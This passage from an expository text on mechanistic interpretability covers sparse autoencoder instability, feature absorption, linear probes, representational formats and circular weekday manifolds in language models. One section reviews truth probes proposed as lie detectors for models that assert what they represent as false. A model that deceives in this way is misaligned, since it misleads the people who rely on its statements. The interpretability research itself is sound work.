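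A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. If a layer had one best dictionary and training reliably found it, the seed wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, with different seeds.

Each latent in an SAE has one direction for reading the activation and another for rebuilding it. For each kind of direction, Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that made the directions as similar as possible on average. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of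 at most about 45 degrees.

Even by this fairly generous standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of them. For SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared latents had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another SAE responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

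Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that careful training can make SAEs much more consistent. They chose the best settings for each type of SAE and reported a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This figure is the average cosine of the paired latents, so it is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, which is the share that pass a threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's test. Song and colleagues' results were better than that, with a cosine above 0.58 for 83 per cent of pairs. But their dictionary was half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries are more consistent.

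Song and colleagues found that latents that are active more often are also more consistent. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with higher cosine similarity also had more similar automatic descriptions. When a language model compared the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs scored 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

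Song and colleagues ranked TopK SAEs as the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the standard penalty agreed more. A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose's finding. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. For standard SAEs with a similar number of active latents, the figures were 81 and 0.3 per cent, but these SAEs rebuilt the activations less accurately. Song and colleagues' ranking may differ because their standard SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average cosine.

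Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting a random set of stable latents worsened the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

More training reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it. After ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the latents were still unstable, and the figure had stopped falling. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already produced reconstructions almost as good as the reference's. An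 accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another SAE would find the same latents.

### Larger dictionaries and missing letters

A researcher also has to decide how many latents an SAE should have. Larger SAEs might only add features that smaller ones missed. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

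Some latents in the larger SAEs had no close counterpart in the smaller ones. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Adding latents like this to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE must have missed some information. Other latents in the larger SAEs represented information that the smaller ones already captured, either as narrower versions of a single latent or as combinations of several.

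The penalty on total latent strength helps to explain why SAEs learn combinations. Suppose a network represents blue by the direction (1, 0) and square by (0, 1), so that a blue square produces (1, 1). An SAE with separate latents for blue and square activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent for blue squares, with the direction (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds the activation equally well at a strength of only 1.41. Leask and colleagues point out that, for the same network, an SAE with room for six latents might learn three colours and three shapes, while one with room for nine might learn all nine combinations.

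To see whether real latents were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The splits used about four parts per latent and accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, so they show that latents share parts, but not that a latent consists entirely of such parts.

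Combinations can also leave gaps in a latent that seems easy to understand. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with a latent that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", which had a separate latent. When they deleted the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Deleting only the part of that latent's direction that did not lie along a probe for initial S made no significant difference. The "short" latent therefore encoded the word's initial S instead of the general S latent, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

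"Short" always begins with S, so, as with the blue square, using one latent for both properties incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause in a simulation with four properties in perpendicular directions. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one property occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a latent with a gap like the one for S. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

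### Random networks and random latents

Researchers often defend their latents by showing that people or language models can describe them. In the usual automatic test, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second tries to predict from that description where else the latent will be active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially the larger ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input to a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word produced a different input each time it occurred, and left the model's other weights unchanged. The scores were then close to chance.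 A network with random weights still responds consistently to a given word, and a latent that is active on one word is easy to describe. Latents responded to a wider variety of words in later layers than in earlier ones, but only in the trained models.

Agreement between seeds is a better test of whether features are a natural kind than how easily they can be described. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had convincing descriptions. Being easy to describe therefore can't be one of the shared properties that would make features a natural kind, since latents from an untrained network have it too. Stability can be one of those properties, because it depends on something the network has learned.

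In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In a looser version, they could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The looser version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language Parisians speak, the looser version scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

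These results are less damaging to SAEs than they sound. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and a move of 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning. SAEs with completely fixed directions did worse, accounting for 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs, and scoring about 0.6 on editing. Still, 0.6 is high for latents with random directions, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything in particular in the network.

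### Do probes and latents agree?

Researchers can check an SAE independently by training a probe for a concept and seeing whether any latent has a similar direction. Chanin and colleagues did this for words' first letters and found that one latent, or at most a few, stood out as similar to each letter's probe. However, no SAE they tested matched the probes' accuracy. Absorption explains some of the latents' errors, such as when the latent for S misses words like "short" that the probe gets right.

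Part of the gap is expected, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of the property being tested. But if latents were the model's own units, they should have an advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested for this advantage in four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. SAE latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), the difference of class means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, and SAEs were not competitive at either detection or steering.

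Two results from 2026 suggest that a latent can predict a concept without being the model's feature for it. Korznikov and colleagues searched each SAE for the single latent that best predicted each concept, such as a text's language, its topic or the author's profession. At one setting, the best latents in an SAE with fixed random directions averaged 0.70 accuracy, the same as those in an ordinary SAE. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Ghosh and colleagues found that accuracy on this kind of test hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training tokens. Two SAEs can therefore be equally good at identifying French text even if almost none of the latents in one closely match latents in the other.

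### A direction for truth

The best-known disagreement between probes is about truth. If a language model had a feature that tracked whether a statement was true, researchers might be able to detect when the model asserted something it represented as false. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. They trained it on some topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on another. Its accuracy averaged 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model.

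Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes on ordinary statements and then tried them on statements negated with the word "not". Accuracy fell to around the level of guessing, and sometimes below it, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

Marks and Tegmark answered in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that the training examples were the problem. A probe can learn a property that correlates with truth in those examples instead of truth itself, and some such properties correlate with falsehood in statements that contain "not". Probes they trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better. They also found that the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements gave a direction that classified new statements about as well as other probes did, but adding it to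 the activations had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true. In the two-neuron example, too, directions that read a property equally well had different effects.

*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, explains the failures on negation more precisely. In several models, they found that true and false statements differed along two directions, one that tracked truth for all statements and another that reversed when the statement was negated. The invented activations below have the same structure, with the first number positive for true statements and the second positive for statements that mention the right country.

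| Statement | Activation | Reading along (1, 2) | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference of means for the first two statements gives the direction (1, 2). This direction classifies both of them correctly but both negated statements incorrectly, so a probe can do worse than guessing on negated statements. With all four statements, the difference of means lies along (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly. Two probes that seem to locate the model's representation of truth in different directions can therefore be tracking different contents.

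It is still unclear whether one direction is enough for every kind of truth. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in models' own answers. The probes often failed on tasks that required a different skill from the one they were trained on, and Orgad and colleagues concluded that models represent truthfulness in several ways. Bao, Zhang and colleagues found better generalisation in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), where probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically more complex ones and on question answering. However, not every model they tested had a consistent direction for truth, and the more capable models had clearer ones.

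### Faulty tools or no single answer?

Barez and colleagues list absorption and instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. These count as failures only if there is a correct result for an SAE to find. In a simulation, researchers know the correct result because they choose the directions that make up the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for each direction. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other popular types of SAE recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. The activations contained enough information to identify the directions, so the fault lay with these three SAEs. When some directions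 were much rarer than others, as is realistic for language, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Absorption is a fault of the same sort. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, each property had its own direction, and the SAE mixed two of them. In Gemma, a probe detected the first letter of "short" when the latent for S did not. The failures of the early truth probes were also faults, since better examples corrected many of them. So is the disagreement between SAEs that disappears with more data.

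Gerasimov and colleagues simulated a harder case, with 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds reliably recovered the other 80. But a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, because a point in a plane can be reconstructed from many different sets of directions. Different SAEs did tend to find the same plane.

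Unstable latents in GPT-2 show a similar pattern. They occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the region they occupy in one SAE closely approximates the region in another. The resemblance is loose, because this region has around 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space, far more than a plane. The simulation also had 20 correct directions, some of which Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered by a different method, whereas nobody put particular directions into GPT-2. If GPT-2's later layers respond to a point's position in the region and not to any particular directions, the region is the vehicle, and the question of which directions are the real features has no answer.

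There may also be no single correct size for a feature. Whether GPT-2 has one feature for Einstein or several for his profession, nationality and fame depends partly on how many latents the researcher allows. Evidence about how later layers use the activation might support one division on one task and a different division on another.

These results also bear on whether features are a natural kind, because they show which facts about a latent help predict whether it will reappear. Knowing that it is a feature in some SAE helps very little, and less than knowing the type of SAE and how often the latent is active. Defenders of features as real units can point to the stable latents, which recur whatever the seed, account for most of the reconstruction, and largely disappear when the network is random. Researchers did not design SAEs to have these properties, but they have mostly tested for them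 among latents, which all represent a feature as a single direction.

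## In what formats do networks encode content?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2 with different random seeds agreed more on the region that unstable latents occupy than on the latents themselves. This suggests that networks may not store all content as single directions. Researchers need a way to tell formats apart before they can find out which ones a network uses.

### Formats as sets of operations

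People usually explain formats by comparing them to sentences, pictures and maps. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* that these comparisons often mislead. We make maps and sentences to communicate and interpret them by convention, whereas the parts of a brain respond mechanically to its internal states. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that only a language-like format could explain how people recombine the parts of their thoughts, and that neural networks mostly lacked one. Later networks came close to this ability without explicit symbols or rules, using a structure with no clear counterpart in sentences, pictures or maps.

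Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's own account instead ties format to operations. In their terms, a vehicle's inner constraints limit the values it can take, and its outer constraints are the limits its value places on other vehicles. They compare sorting formats by these constraints to sorting action figures by which limbs move, whether a limb turns freely or clicks between fixed positions, and whether moving one leg also moves the other.

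Their main example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Activity in one cell makes activity more likely in the cells for nearby spots, even though those cells are not next to each other in the brain, as they would be if they were laid out like a map. This structure suits any task that involves nearness, and there is evidence that the same cells also handle distances between abstract concepts. Someone who thought of the system as a map would have expected it to handle only space.

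Even when we know a system's contents and vehicles, we may need to know its format to explain why it finds some tasks easy. Female baboons, for example, track the ranks of families and of individuals within each family. If a baboon stored each dominance relation separately, one change in rank would require many corrections. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggests that baboons use something more like a family tree, in which moving one individual changes all her relations at once.

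*What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) similarly identifies a format by its operations and by what they leave unchanged. Adding an item to a list always changes the list, but adding an item to a set changes nothing if the item is already there. We can therefore tell lists from sets without knowing what either represents.

As with natural kinds, how finely to divide formats depends on what one wants to explain. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani treat formats as clusters with fuzzy boundaries, so that two systems share a format if their differences don't matter for the purpose at hand.

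### The days of the week in two formats

Suppose a layer has to represent which day of the week a text mentions. In one format, each day has its own axis, so Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). In another, the days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart. Each day's coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle, so Monday is (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43).

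| Days apart | Cosine with seven axes | Cosine on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.90 |

If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a later layer can compute how close two days are by taking a dot product. If each day instead has its own perpendicular axis, the dot product of two different days is always 0, so Monday is no more similar to Tuesday than to Thursday.

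The circle also makes it easy to count forward. "Two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. With seven axes, a layer can make the same change by shifting each value two places. The two formats differ more when the number of days varies from text to text. If the day is at (a, b) on one circle and the number of days is at (c, d) on another, the answer is (ac − bd, ad + bc), which takes four multiplications. If the day and the number of days each have seven axes, the layer has to multiply all 49 pairs of values.

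The axes represent combinations of days better than the circle does. If a shop opens on Mondays and Wednesdays, its opening days are (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and deleting Monday leaves Wednesday intact. On the circle, adding Monday to Wednesday gives (0.78, 0.97), which points in the same direction as Tuesday. Adding all seven days gives (0, 0), which is also the result when no day is mentioned.

Both formats allow a later layer to detect a single day. On the circle, the dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.8 responds only to Monday. A probe for Monday would therefore succeed in either format, so a researcher could not predict from its success alone what adding Wednesday would do.

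### Directions, distances and arbitrary codes

Mallory, who thinks that language models mix several formats, accepts that directions carry content but argues that distances between activations do too. Transformers can use these distances because they have attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. An attention head transforms the activations of two tokens and takes the dot product of the results, which helps determine how much information it copies between them. The amount copied therefore depends on how the two activations are related. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress their input into a single running state and have no operation for comparing tokens.

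*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas 2024) gives an example from BERT, an early transformer. Researchers could recover how far apart two words were in a sentence's grammatical tree from the positions of the words' activations in a middle layer. The distance is a relation between the two words, so a researcher who looked for a grammatical feature in either word's activation alone could miss it. Klein allows that transformers represent facts about grammatical structure, but he argues that the operations they perform on the residual stream support nothing more structured than a list, so he would not conclude that BERT has a tree-like format.

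Mallory's third case is arbitrary codes, in which the relations between vehicles don't correspond to anything in what they represent. Some ways of numbering tokens are like this, since a word with a higher number isn't more of anything. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a possible case inside the network. In a sentence such as "the duck is on the capybara", adding together a vector for each animal would lose the information about which is on top. A network might instead attach matching labels to the items that belong together, as a cloakroom attendant gives the same number to a coat and its owner. Such a label would have its own direction, but a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would find no consistent meaning.

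Wattenberg and Viégas also describe how a network could represent the same content with two directions in one layer. If an attention head copies information from the previous token, it may rotate that information to keep it separate from what the layer represents about the current token. A toxic word then activates one direction at its own position and another at the next. Both directions represent toxicity, but subtracting one may affect the output much more than subtracting the other. Wattenberg and Viégas call this speculative, but think it might help explain why the best direction for detecting a property is often not the best one for steering it.

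Mallory also distinguishes analogue structure from structural representation. A set of vehicles has an analogue structure if the relations between them match relations in the world, as the heights of liquid in a thermometer match temperatures. The vehicles form a structural representation only if the system also uses those relations in its computations. Maley replies in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that the two are the same type of representation. A thermometer uses one magnitude to represent another, and a map does the same in more dimensions, with distances on paper representing distances on the ground.

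They also disagreed about how exact the match must be. Mallory had required it to be one to one. Maley points out that a thermometer might rise only in whole centimetres, with 101 possible heights for a continuous range of temperatures. It would still represent temperature, because a greater height would always mean a higher temperature. Mallory now agrees that many temperatures can share a height, as long as the order matches.

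Mallory still keeps the distinction, because a system can have a neat structure that none of its operations use. Maley agrees, but thinks that how a system uses a representation should be kept separate from what type of representation it is. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Network researchers have reason to keep Mallory's distinction whatever they call it, because a plot of the activations can reveal a circle, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it. Shea, a philosopher whom Mallory cites, describes intermediate cases. Similar firing rates can stand for similar numbers of objects, and this organisation can help a brain add the numbers even when it falls short of structural representation.

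### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions, has a good deal of support. Researchers can use linear probes to read sentiment, the positions of pieces in a board game, and the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations, and they can often change its behaviour by adding a direction to those activations. But these results support different claims, which people often treat as one.

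Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. They use "feature" for a property of the input that has a numerical value, so it exists whether or not any network represents it. Suppose there are m such properties, with values z₁ to zₘ for a given text. *Linear representation* means that the activation x is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

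*Linear accessibility* means that each property has a second direction, bᵢ, whose dot product with x is close to zᵢ. Steering relies on linear representation, linear probes rely on linear accessibility, and SAEs assume both.

A network can write a property along one direction and read it along another. Suppose it writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.71, 0.71), which are only 45 degrees apart. It can still read each property perfectly, using (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1.41) for "happy". The dot product of (1, −1) with the "cat" writing direction is 1, and with the "happy" writing direction it is 0. This works because the reading direction for each property is nearly perpendicular to the writing directions for the others. The writing directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another, although the usual account of superposition suggests they do. "The direction for cats"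 could therefore mean either the direction the network writes along or the one it reads along.

Garg and colleagues then ask how many neurons a layer needs if at most k of the m properties are present at once. If later layers can use any method to read the properties, a classical result about recovering long lists of mostly zeros from short summaries shows that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues proved that if each property has to be readable with a dot product, a number proportional to k² log m is enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons are necessary. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed in the first case but almost quadruples them in the second. Adding a threshold to each reading, as a neuron does, makes little difference.

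This favors the hypothesis because m appears only inside a logarithm. For a given k, going from a thousand properties to a million roughly doubles the number of neurons required, so a layer could store far more properties than it has neurons even if it had to read them linearly. But the proof doesn't establish that language models do this. The lower limit also assumes that every combination of k properties must be readable. A network that tolerated errors on rare combinations might need fewer neurons, and one that was short of neurons could reduce the number it needs by giving up linear access.

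Some small networks appear to distinguish items by magnitude instead of direction. In 2024, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of tokens, and the smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at a different order of magnitude. For example, suppose a network has to store two yes-or-no answers in a single number. It represents yes as 1 and no as −1, and stores the second answer at a tenth of the strength of the first.

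- Yes, yes: 1 + 0.1 = 1.1
- Yes, no: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- No, yes: −1 + 0.1 = −0.9
- No, no: −1 − 0.1 = −1.1

A positive number means that the first answer was yes. But no single threshold gives the second answer, because it is yes for 1.1 and −0.9 and no for 0.9 and −1.1. The network has to work out the first answer, subtract its contribution, and use the sign of the remainder. This code meets Garg and colleagues' definition of linear representation, since the number is a weighted sum of the two answers, but not their definition of linear accessibility.

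Csordás and colleagues' larger networks used linear representations. Their experiment refutes the claim that networks always do so, but it gives little reason to expect similar nonlinear codes in large transformers, which have more dimensions and use different operations.

### Circles and curves in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued that language models also contain representations that don't lie along a line. To distinguish these from one-dimensional representations that a researcher has grouped together, they called a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if one can rotate and shift it so that it splits into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts. Seven separate axes for the days of the week are also reducible,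 because only one is active at a time. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its two coordinates are always linked.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

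They then tested whether models used the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average, the models tended to answer as if the question had named the other day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly. Its circle has what Mallory calls an analogue structure, but the test gave no evidence that GPT-2 used it for arithmetic.

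Even in the larger models, the intervention shows that the circle encodes the day, but not that the model counts forward by rotating it. A model could read the day from the circle and then add by some other method. Feucht and colleagues (2026) reported that Llama solves problems about days and months with base-10 addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites their work as a case in which a model has a circle but doesn't use it for the calculation.

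Gupta and colleagues also question whether the weekdays form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" was nearer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was, as if the space between the days represented the time. Wurgaft and colleagues had moved an activation around the circle and found that the model's output changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues repeated this experiment in Llama 3.1 8B but intervened at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output then changed in steps, hardly moving near each weekday and changing quickly in between. They suggest that the change was smooth at layer 28 because later layers had little chance to amplify or suppress differences between positions on the circle.

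They next checked whether positions between the days on the circle encode anything. Times of day shifted the weekday activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time, but not in that plane.

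Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. When a text left open whether the day was Monday or Tuesday, the activation usually stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted all seven days together and largely preserved the shape of their arrangement.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The steps are weaker evidence for this than the tests of time and uncertainty, because part of the effect comes from the model's tendency to output weekday names, and nobody is sure what causes the regions where small changes have little effect. Days of the week are also discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or other continuous quantities. The format may still be analogue in Maley's sense, just as a clock with a ticking hand is still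 analogue. But in Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's terms, its inner constraints differ from those of a continuous circle. The distance from the centre varies with confidence, but the angle takes only seven values, so a researcher who treated every position on the circle as meaningful would make wrong predictions.

Continuous quantities give better evidence for manifolds. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn at random from around some average. As the average changed, the activations followed a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line between two points on the curve changed the average of the numbers the model predicted, but also made those numbers more scattered. Moving it along the curve changed the average while keeping the scatter about the same, at least over part of the range. Following the curve would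 have had no advantage if only the direction from one average to the other mattered.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width, it uses a curved format to count characters and a linear one to decide where to break. The model represents the number of characters already written on the line as a position on a curved manifold, and attention heads twist the manifold to estimate how much room is left. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a flat boundary separates cases where it should break the line from cases where it shouldn't. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

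Curvature can also make quantities easier to read. If a network placed the seven days in order along a straight line, any threshold that included Wednesday would also include every day on one side of it. If the days were on a circle, a flat boundary could separate any one of them from the rest. Bending a line into a curve therefore lets a later neuron pick out a single value, but it requires at least one more dimension.

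### What SAE designs presuppose

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that each SAE design assumes a particular geometric arrangement of concepts in a network, and that it tends to miss concepts arranged in other ways.

In a standard SAE, a latent is active when a dot product exceeds a threshold, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can respond to Monday alone on the circle of days of the week, but if the days were in a straight line, no latent could respond to Wednesday alone.

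A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles the strength of every latent and leaves their ranking unchanged, so which latents are active depends only on the activation's direction. If confident and doubtful representations of Monday differed only in length, the SAE would use the same latents for both, at different strengths. It also uses the same number of latents for every activation, even though some contents take up more dimensions than others.

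Hindupur and colleagues compared SAE designs on artificial data and on the activations of real models. The usual designs failed to recover concepts that no flat boundary could separate, or that differed in how many dimensions they took up. A new design that allowed for both properties recovered concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that no design is best for every concept and that switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others. Standard and TopK SAEs may therefore find different concepts in the same layer partly because their designs are suited to different formats.

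An SAE can also capture a manifold without making its shape apparent. Two coordinates are enough to specify a point on a circle, but an SAE that used one latent for each would need both to be active at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues explain that the SAE instead tends to learn many latents with similar directions, each covering part of the circle. They discovered the circles only because they grouped these latents. A researcher who examined each latent separately would have found one for Monday and another for Tuesday, with no reason to suspect a circle.

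### Can directions replace a manifold?

If an SAE can rebuild a circle from latents, the circle may be only a set of directions. Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can describe it this way with either two directions or seven.

Two directions describe the circle exactly, because it lies in a plane and every point in a plane is a sum of two directions multiplied by the point's coordinates. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense. But neither coordinate corresponds to anything we would want to call a feature. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and setting it to zero for Monday gives (0, 0), which isn't any day. One can also write every possible activation as a weighted sum of the neurons' own axes, so the hypothesis can't be false if any function of the input counts as a feature.

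Describing the days of the week as seven directions is meaningful, because each direction tracks a day. But the description also leads to mistakes. Someone who knew only that the model had a direction for each day would expect Monday plus Wednesday to represent both days, when on the circle the sum represents Tuesday. To avoid such mistakes, the defender could add the cosines between the directions and the rule that only one day can be active at a time. The longer description is correct because these additions describe the circle, but they are outer constraints, which are part of the format.

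Klein discusses a similar mistake, which other philosophers call the redescription fallacy, in debates about whether language models have human abilities. Some critics argue that a model can't have an ability because it only performs linear algebra. Klein replies that by that reasoning, no computer performs linear algebra either, because it only operates logic gates. Similarly, being able to describe a circle as directions doesn't show that the model has no circle.

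Whether seven directions, one for each day of the week, would leave anything out depends on how later layers use the activations. If those layers can apply one rotation to every day, or if positions between the days have meanings of their own, seven directions leave out something that the model uses. A circle in a plot does not show that either condition holds. Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature is purely statistical, as they acknowledge, so a circle can meet it even if no later layer uses the curve.

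The view that features are directions fits the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B fairly well. Gupta and colleagues found nothing meaningful between the days, and a list of seven states with their cosines would predict most of their results. Character counts are harder for this view to explain. Gurnee and colleagues found families of sparse features that divide the count into ranges, but the count, unlike the week, does not divide naturally into a fixed number of parts. If an SAE with more latents divided the same curve more finely, it would seem to have discovered more features, even though the model had not changed.

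## When does a feature explain what a model does?

A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a large one may give different lists of features for the same layer, and both lists may describe its activations accurately. But researchers mostly want features so they can explain what a model does, such as why it broke a line where it did, and an accurate description of the activations doesn't by itself explain that.

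### What a mechanistic explanation requires

Suppose a language model continues a French news report with "est" rather than "is". Explaining this by saying that the model has a feature for French adds little to the observation that it can tell French from English. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the part of the network that becomes active, show how the French words activate it, and show how its activity makes "est" more likely.

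*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of what a model does. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger system that, for example, picks a word from the network's probabilities. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, make predictions that could turn out false, and trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. The last condition rules out explanations that only cite a correlation, and explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is there to pump blood".

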